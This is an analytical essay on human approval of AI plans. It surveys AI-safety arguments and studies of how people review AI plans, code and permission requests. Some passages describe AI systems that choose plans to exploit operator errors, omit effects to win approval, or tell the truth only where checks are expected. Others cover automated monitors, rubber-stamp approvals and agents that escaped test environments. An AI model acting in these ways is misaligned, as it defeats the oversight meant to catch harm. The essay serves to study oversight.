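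Forecasts of real trials resemble professional review more closely in one respect, because experts predict what an intervention will do and researchers then measure it. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast an experiment on motivation. Online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under different incentives, such as different rates of pay, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. The experts saw the results for three rates of pay and predicted the results of the other 15 treatments.

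The average of all the experts' forecasts was close to the truth and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. The most cited experts and those who worked in the relevant field did no better than the rest. Experts predicted the size of each effect better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments from best to worst, which is mainly what an official needs when choosing one of several policies.

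Experts did much worse at predicting the results of a trial in American gyms. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 four-week programs meant to get people to exercise more, on over 61,000 members of a gym chain. About 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly visits. The researchers asked outside judges, including professors and people who design such programs for a living, to predict the results, but the judges couldn't tell which programs would work best.

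In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured how well 172 campaign messages changed people's minds, then had more than 1,500 political practitioners predict the results. The practitioners did barely better than chance. Even highly experienced practitioners and those who considered themselves experts on the issue did poorly.

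The key-pressing experiment was probably easier to forecast. The experts had three real results to work from, and the treatments included large differences in pay, which have fairly predictable effects. Most of the gym programs had small and similar effects, so chance could easily change their order in the results. Even someone who knew the true effects would have ranked some programs wrongly. The same problem arose with the Spanish wind farms. But officials often choose between options about as similar as the gym programs, and they rarely get three results in advance.

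All three studies told the forecasters which outcome to predict. Nobody asked them whether a gym program might lead to more injuries, or make people exercise less once the rewards stopped. The studies therefore measure how well experts judge a listed effect. Averaging many forecasts helps with such judgments, because one expert's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. But averaging can't reveal an effect that none of the experts was asked about, so an agency that polls fifty experts should also ask each of them what effects the plan might have, before showing them the official list.

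## The proposal that an operator approve an AI's plan before it acts

The students who judged the shortened fault tree could say how often batteries fail, but they largely overlooked the missing ignition system. If an AI listed the effects of its own plan, the operator would only have to judge what is on the list, which is the easier part. Writers on AI safety have discussed this arrangement since the 2000s, mostly in essays and website comments. They offer arguments and invented examples rather than measurements, and they disagree about how much an operator's approval would achieve.

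### A wish granted the wrong way

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. Its owner uses a wheelchair and can't rescue his mother from a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he gives it her photograph and specifies that she should be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

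Yudkowsky argued that the owner hadn't ruled out an explosion because people don't consider plans they find abhorrent. If the owner now forbids explosions, his mother may fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless whoever grants it shares all the wisher's standards.

Some readers have taken the essay to mean that an advanced AI wouldn't understand what people want. Yudkowsky rejected this reading in a note he added in 2024, saying the essay was about how complicated human values are, which matters for getting an AI to pursue them, not about what an AI could predict. In the story, it is the owner who fails to foresee the explosion.

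An approval step would have prevented it. If the pump had displayed "the gas main will explode and your mother will die", the owner would have refused at once, though he had never thought to forbid it. People can recognize many more bad outcomes than they can list in advance, which is the main appeal of having an operator approve a plan.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a more ordinary example. Someone outside Japan asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Almost any user asked to approve the ticket would refuse, though few would think to forbid it beforehand.

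### A tool that shows its plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for building AI that proposes plans and leaves people to carry them out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces his idea of "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky developed it in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument.

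Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. As he described it, such a tool first calculates which action would best achieve a goal, then summarizes the calculation for the user, including likely intermediate outcomes and other good options. An "agent" would carry out the action instead of summarizing it. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because it wouldn't be trying to maximize anything.

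Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that summarizing a plan is much harder than it sounds. If a chess computer advises moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't verify for themselves that the protein will fold into the predicted shape. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, but the operator would then be relying on a trial rather than on reading the plan.

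Designers could require plans that people understand, but Yudkowsky expected this to cause other problems. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will soon die of it and that nothing can be done. The patient understands this reply, which may be accurate, and kills himself. His death meets the request because it gets rid of the disease at no cost.

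Stuart Armstrong described the dependence on summaries in more detail in *Tools versus agents* (2012). An AI's plan would probably be a list of instructions such as funding one laboratory, e-mailing a certain politician and typing a sequence of commands. An operator couldn't predict the outcome from these steps and would have to rely on the AI's summary. If the designers' rules for a good summary leave out something important, such as people's autonomy, the summaries will omit it too. Asking people to pick the best of several summaries doesn't solve this, because they don't know what the plans would do. Armstrong thought the best available check was to test some summaries, but he considered this weak protection.

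Some of Armstrong's commenters objected that he assumed an AI far more powerful and opaque than the one Karnofsky had in mind. That seems right, and it explains much of the disagreement. Karnofsky's argument works well for a route planner, whose user knows what a road is and can see where the route goes. It works less well for plans that are harder to follow, which are the ones people would most want a capable AI to make. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

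### When a preview helps

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "genie" for an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. He suggested that a genie could preview the most important aspects of a command's likely outcome and ask the user to confirm. An AI that pursued long-range goals independently could offer the same preview. Bostrom added that whether and how to use a preview was less obvious than it might seem.

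Someone has to decide which aspects are salient. Katja Grace discussed this in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), her notes for a reading group on the book. She imagined a genie that mostly understands its user's values but is wrong in some way that would make the outcome catastrophic. The genie has to summarize a large, complicated future in a short conversation. The fatal detail is probably subtle, because a genie that mostly understands the user would have avoided anything blatant. The user will therefore notice the detail only if the genie points it out.

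Her argument implies that the value of a preview depends on what the AI knows about the user:

- If the AI knows that the user would hate an effect, it can drop the plan without asking.
- If it suspects that the user might object, it can describe the effect and ask. The preview is useful here.
- If it wrongly believes that the user wouldn't mind, it has no particular reason to mention the effect.

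This is a strong argument against relying on previews to correct an AI's mistakes about values. It is weaker when the preview is long or the user asks many questions, because the user may then come across a detail that the AI considered unimportant.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on asking the operator

*Task-directed AGI*, a page on the reference website Arbital, describes an AI that carries out limited orders from people, each achievable with a bounded amount of effort. Such an AI could question its user before and during a task if it recognized that something was unclear. In the comments, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued about how much this would help.

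Yudkowsky defended an AI that tries not to affect anything unnecessarily and tells the operator about the large effects it still expects, so that the operator can check them. The AI then acts, and people observe the results before giving it another order. He accepted that it would avoid some harmless effects and ask some pointless questions. In return, it wouldn't need to know exactly what people consider harmful. It could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term influence of burrito-making AI on society. Yudkowsky thought an AI that people could trust to judge harm by itself would, more likely than not, be much harder to build.

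Christiano first objected that the arrangement would "rapidly become impractical" if people had to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. The work could also multiply, because an operator may need advice from other AI systems, which need approvals of their own. If each approval requires help from an AI that needs five more approvals, the original decision has taken 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 approvals after three rounds. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Karnofsky in 2012, noting that a computer reallocates its memory without a person's permission. Most software acts without approval because getting human advice takes too much effort or adds too little.

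Christiano also argued that predicting the person's answer would work nearly as well as asking for it. He described a "pseudo-genie" that only occasionally consults a person in situations where an ordinary genie always would. The rest of the time, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. The predictions would sometimes be wrong, but he expected the errors to be mostly harmless, because even a mediocre model of a person should predict that the person won't give an order that gets them killed.

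If Christiano is right, an operator adds protection only in cases where they say something the AI wouldn't have predicted. In his replies, Yudkowsky mostly tried to find such cases, but one reply raised a different problem. An AI that looks for plans a person would approve might find "a case where you'd approve something extreme by mistake". The AI's prediction would then be correct, because the person would approve the plan.

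The chance that an operator approves a harmful plan depends on how the AI chooses which plan to propose, even if the operator is equally careful each time. Suppose an AI can think of 10,000 plans for a task, 100 of them seriously harmful. The operator would approve 5,000 of the harmless plans and, by mistake, 2 of the harmful ones. If the AI picks at random from the plans that the operator would approve, the chance of a harmful one is 2 in 5,002, or about 0.04%. But suppose those two score highest on the AI's measure of success, perhaps because they take a dangerous shortcut that is hard to see. An AI that always picks the highest-scoring plan that the operator would approve will then pick a harmful one every time.

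Christiano agreed that something might go wrong if an AI optimized its plans to escape objection, but he thought this should never happen in a properly designed system. The main question is therefore whether designers can prevent the search from exploiting the operator's mistakes. Asking a real person doesn't settle this, because the same search could find plans that the person would wrongly approve.

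Yudkowsky's other examples favour the real person more clearly. In a comment, Yudkowsky (2015) imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, but its balls are white, and anyone looking inside would see the mistake immediately. He considered this possibility the reason to keep people involved.

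Yudkowsky also worried that small errors in prediction could add up. Suppose a plan goes through ten independent checks, and the operator has a 30% chance of noticing a danger at each. A real operator will miss it all ten times with probability 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. But an AI that predicts the operator's most likely response at each check will predict ten misses and go ahead. He thought this exact case unlikely, because people who miss a danger once tend to miss it again, so the real checks would probably fail too. An AI could also avoid the error by predicting the result of all ten checks together. Still, predictions that are each reasonable can together lead to a disaster that a real operator would probably have stopped.

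By this stage they agreed on a good deal. Yudkowsky accepted that developers could probably convert a safe AI that consults people into one that mostly predicts their answers, if its predictions were really accurate. But he doubted that the AI systems worth building would be reliable enough at the most critical moments. Neither had evidence about how accurate such predictions would be.

Christiano's objection about cost is strongest for routine decisions, where a wrong prediction does little damage. It is weaker for a few irreversible ones, since a company can usually spare an hour of someone's time before an AI spends the company's savings. Shavit and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which the user approves actions such as a large irreversible payment and the AI logs the others, which should be easier to undo.

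### Whether the operator recognizes a bad effect

All these proposals depend on the operator recognizing a bad effect once the AI has described it. An operator would clearly recognize the danger of the exploding gas main. But the thistle weevil's reviewers gave little weight to a known danger, and Merck had a harmless explanation for the heart attacks in the rofecoxib trial. Even when the AI names an effect, the operator may not know how large it will become or whether a reassuring explanation for it is true.

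Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, a short page by Yudkowsky, describes a problem that designers must solve. The AI has to identify outcomes that fulfil the task and find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them. The user must then be able to verify, by asking further questions, that the plan "is actually okay". The page doesn't explain how the user could do this.

The operator's questions are most useful when the plan mentions an effect but describes it badly. To ask about an effect that the plan leaves out, the operator has to think of it first, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people are poor at this.

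An operator can confirm that every step in a plan makes sense and still not know whether its list of effects is complete, because those effects depend on rivers, customers or computer systems that the plan may not mention. A plan differs in this way from a formal mathematical proof, which contains everything the checker needs. Bostrom gave proofs, which may be very hard to find but easy to check, as a case in which people could use answers from an AI they didn't trust.

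### How an effect fails to reach the operator

An operator who recognizes every bad effect they read about can still miss one. The AI may not have predicted the effect, may have predicted it but left it out of the report, or may have listed it among thousands of others.

An AI can fail to predict an effect through ignorance or error, as Merton's planners did. Asking it more questions may not help, because it answers them from the same incomplete knowledge. If an AI with no data on arsenic had planned the Bangladeshi wells, it could have answered every question about water quality honestly without mentioning the arsenic. An operator who knew about the arsenic might have supplied the missing fact.

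Yudkowsky's rule about avoiding unnecessary effects offers some protection here. The AI can't deliberately avoid an effect it hasn't predicted, but a plan that changes less will usually have fewer effects of every kind, including unlisted ones. Choosing reversible plans also helps, provided somebody notices the harm in time.

An AI may also predict an effect but not mention it because it doesn't expect the operator to care. A forum commenter who signs as Eli proposed a system that would simulate many plans, rank them by how much the user would like them, and point out the consequences most likely to upset the user. Eli noted that if the AI's model of the user lacks an important preference, a plan that violates that preference can rank highly, and the system won't flag the violation. Eli thought that teams of people could reduce this risk by exploring the simulations for a long time. They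 could find effects that the AI had predicted but not flagged, though not effects missing from the simulation.

Yudkowsky's AI would instead report large effects, whether or not it expects anyone to mind them. This avoids relying on a complete model of the operator's preferences, but someone has to define "large". Erasing a company's backups or adding a trace of arsenic to well water changes very little physically. Bostrom similarly warned that a measure of impact has to match people's sense of which impacts are large or small. An AI could report both large effects and those it expects the operator to dislike. That would catch more than either rule alone, but the report would be longer.

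Both rules assume that the AI is trying to inform the operator. An AI that seeks approval might leave out an effect because mentioning it would lead the operator to reject the plan. One precaution is to investigate a random sample of the AI's claims thoroughly. If they are all true, most of its other claims are probably true as well. Bostrom pointed out that a deceptive AI could get around this by telling the truth only where it expected people to be able to check.

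The simplest way for an AI to avoid leaving out effects is to report all of them, but then the operator may not find the one that matters. Suppose an AI predicts 5,000 effects of a plan and the operator spends 30 seconds on each. Reading the list takes about 42 hours. If the AI reports only the 50 effects it ranks as most important, reading takes 25 minutes, but the operator has to rely on the ranking and won't see the effect that matters if the AI ranked it below the top 50.

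Shavit and colleagues worry about the same problem with ordinary AI assistants. A user who has to approve many actions must decide too quickly to think properly about each, so approval may become a "rubber stamp". The user also needs enough context to understand what an action will lead to, but the record of an AI's reasoning can run to thousands of words per action, which may be more than anyone can follow. They mention minimum review times as one possible remedy, though experiments are needed to find out how real users behave.

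They also suggest having a second AI read the record and look for trouble. It could work much faster than a person, but an input that makes the first AI malfunction might affect the second in the same way. They leave open how this monitor could look for harms that nobody has thought of. A monitor can help with an effect buried on page 400. It can help with an unreported effect if it sees the first AI's full predictions and not just the report. It can help with an unpredicted effect only if it knows something the first AI doesn't.

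After an accident, an investigator who has only the approved plan can find an effect that was buried in it. But if the plan doesn't list the effect, the investigator can't tell whether the AI failed to predict it or predicted it and left it out. In the first case, the developers may need to give the AI better data. In the second, they need to change what it reports or find out whether it was hiding something. Keeping the AI's full predictions, as well as the report the operator read, would give the investigator a chance to tell which happened.

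## Studies of people checking the plans and work of AI systems

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much protection an operator adds, but neither had data on how well people check an AI's plans. Researchers have recently begun to collect such data. In most studies, they give people a plan or finished work with a known fault and count how many find it. Companies also keep records of how often their users and engineers approve what an AI proposes.

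### Plans that users could edit

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked through six everyday tasks with an AI assistant built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation that used no real money. The researchers knew that three of the six plans were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the rest could not. About half of each group could correct the assistant while it carried out the plans.

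The trust figures in the table below come from the 127 people who couldn't edit. The last two columns show how often the assistant got the task right when nobody could correct it along the way.

| Task | Initial plan | Users who trusted the plan | Correct result, no editing | Correct result, users could edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 66% |
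| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 96% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | Correct | 85% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% |

On average, these people trusted both the flawed plans and the correct plans 87% of the time, so their trust didn't indicate which plans were flawed. He and colleagues suspect that the flawed plans were too plausible, since each had a clear structure and covered most of the task. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

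Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, but they corrected few of the flaws. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Editing raised the success rate on this task from zero to about one in ten, a statistically significant gain. The other two flawed plans were no better on average after editing, and the correct plans got slightly worse. The drop in success on the alarm task was also statistically significant. An operator who edits plans can therefore add faults as well as remove them.

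The participants had little at stake, since the bonus was five pence for each good plan or correct result. GPT-3.5-turbo was also already an old model. The currency flaw broke a rule of the study's software that participants had learned in a short tutorial, so those who missed it did not necessarily miss anything that would look dangerous in ordinary life.

The credit card and Japan tasks show a different problem, which is that the quality of a plan doesn't always match the result. The credit card plan was flawed but usually produced the right result, so the people who trusted it were not badly wrong. The Japan plan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across the study, the assistant got the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was good, so an operator who judged every plan perfectly would still have approved about one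 failure for every two successes.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether a prompt could make reviewers more careful. They had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error. For example, the plan for tidying up city council minutes left out an essential step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to name an assumption behind one of the plan's steps, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

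People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who imagined a failed step, and the researchers favour the assumptions prompt. But people given that prompt did not do significantly better than people given no prompt. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of correct feedback with the assumptions prompt were less than half the odds with no prompt. Because the raw and adjusted results conflict, the experiment is a weak basis for choosing either prompt.

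Both prompts also begin with a step that is already in the plan. Someone thinking hard about step 5 isn't looking for the step that should have followed it, just as the students who judged the shortened car diagram concentrated on the branches they could see. The reviewers in this experiment could compare the plan with the instructions and the original minutes, but an operator looking for an unlisted effect often has nothing similar to check against.

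### Checking work that looks finished

People may miss faults in an AI's results as well as in its plans. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first study, participants used the agent to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which it did six times. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

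Another participant was ordering food. The agent's log recorded that it had added three items, and the participant read and believed this, but the order contained only two. Someone could find that error only by checking the order itself, however carefully they read the log.

In the second study, people judged finished answers using different kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they gave an acceptable verdict on 9 of 23 wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they did so on 15 of 23. The questions differed between summaries, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable.

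The researchers then built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right. The study had only 12 participants, so a moderate gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. Still, an operator's confidence after using a well-designed display is poor evidence that the work is sound.

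People are much better at catching an AI's mistakes when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed an automatic check, and sometimes it had a defect that the check didn't detect. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the check failed, but they often missed the defects it didn't detect and were still highly confident. Some ran only generic tests, while others found evidence of the defect and misread it.

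An unlisted effect, such as the arsenic in the Bangladeshi wells, is like a silent defect, because nobody has set up a check for it.

Some researchers conclude that people should take part while the AI works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that divides its work into steps that users can inspect and change as it goes. Sixteen people tried both this agent and an ordinary one, and taking part affected the results and how well people understood the task. The Japan trip in *Plan-Then-Execute* gives this idea some support, because success rose from 6% to 23% when users could step in during the work. But more than three-quarters of those trips still went wrong, and stepping in takes up people's time, which was Christiano's worry.

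### Approving one request after another

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly.

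The 97% doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. The 39% is also hard to interpret, because a user may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem. The contrast suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command, which favours plan approval, but it doesn't show how many of the approved plans had harmful effects.

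Anthropic also ran a more direct test, with 1,053 paid testers who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through a coding session, the testers saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, compared with about 5% when testers had already answered 50 or more requests.

The testers had an easier job than an operator looking for an unlisted effect, since the danger was in the text in front of them. But they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and a developer protecting a company's own database would probably refuse more often. The decline during a session fits the worry that people stop checking requests carefully when they have to approve them frequently. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest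 from the start, which could explain some of the decline.

### More code than reviewers can read

Engineers who review code for a living have more reason to be careful than paid testers, but they can also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. It analyses the records of 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests, which are packages of code changes that developers submit, usually for someone else to review, before the changes join the main program. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. By then the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

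Because there were also more developers, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and many of the rest were approved without comment. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

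These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled about 310. The number that no person reviewed therefore rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so the reviewers as a group did a greater amount of careful work than before but did not keep up with the growth in pull requests.

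He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They say the share of pull requests that reviewers accepted was essentially flat, although they give a decline from 91% to 85% in a footnote. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.

The acceptance rate can't show whether reviewers missed more, because it records the reviewers' own decisions. The revert rate is better evidence, but it still depends on someone noticing a problem, tracing it to a particular change and deciding to undo it. Suppose reviewers miss harmful effects in 20 of every 1,000 changes, and engineers later notice and undo half of those changes. The revert rate is then 1%. If reviewers start to miss 40 per 1,000 and engineers notice and undo only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%, but the number of harmful changes left in the program has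 tripled, from 10 to 30 per 1,000. Engineers could well notice a smaller share when fewer of them have read the code.

Engineers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the change that caused it. The researchers estimate that AI use raised bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times their earlier level, and all pull requests to 1.8 times. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. As a partial check, they looked at what developers submitted in the two weeks after an AI-written change and found that bug fixes were no more common than new features. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

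### AI systems as reviewers

The software company handled the extra code mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. Whether this protects anyone depends on which faults the AI finds that people would have missed and how many false alarms it raises.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the check blocked. Without that share, the 89% is hard to judge, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

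In the same experiment, the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. They had refused 13.6% overall, so they did worse on the commands where a second check was most needed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the automated check alone. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, and these testers weren't trying to catch what a machine had missed. But an operator who works alongside an automated check should ask how often people catch the cases it misses, because their overall success rate may overstate how well they do on those cases.

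Scientific peer review provides better evidence on false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct. An editor who received 20 such points could expect about 16 to be correct and 4 to be wrong, and would have to work out which ones were wrong.

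Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism of the same part of a paper more often (20.9% of the time) than two people did (3.4%) or a person and an AI did (5.1%). Adding one AI to a human panel therefore brings in nearly as many new criticisms as adding another person, but a second AI brings in fewer. Three AI reviewers together criticized 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel did, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms.

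People who have used AI reviews seem to share this mixed view. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, tried them for its 2026 meeting and surveyed authors and reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their view of the paper. The survey measured opinions rather than counting errors, and an author may find a review useful because it is kind.

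AI can also write the documents that reviewers read. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that a system called AutoIND cut the time needed to draft drug-trial applications by about 97%. An AI could draft environmental impact statements in a similar way. This might give experts more time to look for missing effects, or it might give them more to read, as happened to the software company's reviewers. An AI that learned from earlier statements might also leave out the same effects they did.

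An AI that forecasts well could help reviewers judge the size of a listed effect. But the usual forecasting test, like the one on gym programs, wouldn't show whether it can think of effects that aren't on the list. A more relevant test would give the AI the original file on an old dam or drug, ask it to list the effects, and compare its list with what happened. The researchers would need projects whose effects became known only after the AI's training ended, because otherwise it might remember them.

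### Effects in the world

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The experiments with the currency plan, the council minutes and the silent defects all fit that description. In each, the researchers already knew about the fault in the plan or the code, so they were measuring how well people find errors that someone else has found. The plan for the Bangladeshi wells would have passed as sound in an experiment that checked only a plan's steps.

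Researchers can't easily plant an effect they haven't thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related limit on testing agents before release. People build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions one might take or every way it might fail. The paper concludes that people need to supervise agents while they run.

Anthropic came closer to measuring real effects when it examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among those that used the automated check, 2.4% did. The comparison isn't a fair trial, because users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm. It also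 covers only flagged sessions, so both figures probably omit kinds of harm that the safety systems weren't built to recognize.

In 2026 AI laboratories also disclosed tests in which agents had reached real computer systems outside the test environment. The staff who set up the tests studied AI systems for a living, but had not foreseen that the agents could do this.

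## How far the human record carries over to an AI's plans

Researchers have followed large sets of drugs for years after approval, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI plans that operators approved. A rough substitute is to calculate what a failure rate from the human record would mean for an operator, though there are good reasons to doubt that the rate applies to AI plans.

### Borrowing the drug figures

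Of the 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, 3 left the market for safety reasons and 71 had at least one postmarket safety event. If AI plans failed at one of these rates, independently of one another, the formula used earlier for unlisted effects would give the chance that at least one plan fails.

| Plans approved | Chance of at least one failure, at the withdrawal rate (3 in 222) | At the rate of any safety event (71 in 222) |
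|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 32% |
| 3 | 4% | 69% |
| 10 | 13% | 98% |
| 50 | 49% | over 99% |
| 200 | 93% | over 99% |

An operator who approved one plan a week would therefore have about an even chance of a failure as serious as a drug withdrawal within a year. This is only an illustration. Three withdrawals are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard calculation gives a range of about 0.3% to 3.9%, so the chance of at least one failure in 50 plans would be between 13% and 86%.

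Even a more precise rate for drugs wouldn't be an estimate for AI plans. Whether a dangerous drug leaves the market depends partly on whether patients have another treatment, and many safety events concern risks that were on the label from the start. AI plans have no close equivalent of either. They also range from renaming a file to redesigning a power grid, so a single rate for all of them would mean little. The rate among approved plans also depends on how many harmful ones the AI proposes, which we can't learn from the drug record.

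The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Fifty plans at the withdrawal rate contain about 0.7 failures on average. If the failures are independent, there is a 49% chance of at least one, and usually only one. If all 50 plans come from the same AI and share a blind spot, so that either all of them fail or none does, the chance of any failure drops to 1.4%, but it would mean 50 failures at once. Plans from one AI probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

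### Why the record may flatter operators

Drug reviewers usually know something about similar drugs. Even among the 52 cancer drugs in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 30 belonged to an existing class. Their reviewers could ask whether the new drug shared the known dangers of an older one, as reviewers of timolol eye drops could have done. Some AI plans will be just as familiar, such as moving a company's files to a new server. But people will presumably want a capable AI to find approaches nobody has tried, and an operator reviewing one of those has no earlier case to consult.

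The FDA's reviews are also slow. The median review of the 222 drugs lasted 311 days, as Fricker reported, and fewer than a quarter took under 200 days. According to Pink Sheet's *Podium Finish*, the agency approved 61 novel drugs in 2024. A typical developer at the software company that doubled its output with AI submitted that many code changes in about six weeks. An operator can choose to spend months reviewing an important plan, but that wait seems long when an AI writes the plan in minutes.

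FDA also refuses to approve some applications as submitted. Such refusals made up 21% of its decisions on novel drugs in 2024, compared with 5% in 2015. By the time a company applies, hundreds or thousands of people have usually taken the drug. An operator who has only an AI's written plan is more like an official reading about a dam that has not been built.

An operator may also have more at stake than a drug reviewer. FDA staff don't profit from the drugs they approve, but the operator gave the AI its task and presumably wants the result. Merton's immediacy of interest therefore affects both the planner and the reviewer. The Army Corps of Engineers was in this position on one of the projects Culhane audited, when it denied a harm that another agency had predicted. A company could reduce the problem by having someone outside the project approve the plan.

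### Why the record may be too harsh

Kelsey had to wait for Merrell to reply each time she asked for better evidence. An operator can put 500 questions to an AI in an afternoon, and the AI won't get tired or take offence. This is an advantage when the AI knows the answer and the operator thinks of the question. Arbital lists as unsolved the problem of how to have an AI explain things without making it search for whatever scores best as an explanation. Such a search might find answers that satisfy the operator without informing them.

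An AI could also make predictions that are easier to check. Most forecasts in Culhane's impact statements had no numbers, probably in part because numbers take work to produce. An AI could simulate a plan many times and give every listed effect a size, a date and a probability with little extra work. Auditors would then have far fewer vague forecasts like "sufficient capacity" to interpret. The list would still leave out any effect that the simulation didn't model.

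An operator can tell an AI to keep its side effects small, which nobody can do with a drug. Designing an AI that does this is harder than giving the instruction. On the same Arbital page, Yudkowsky warns that a naive version might go to extremes to minimize its measured impact on the universe, which would itself be an enormous effect.

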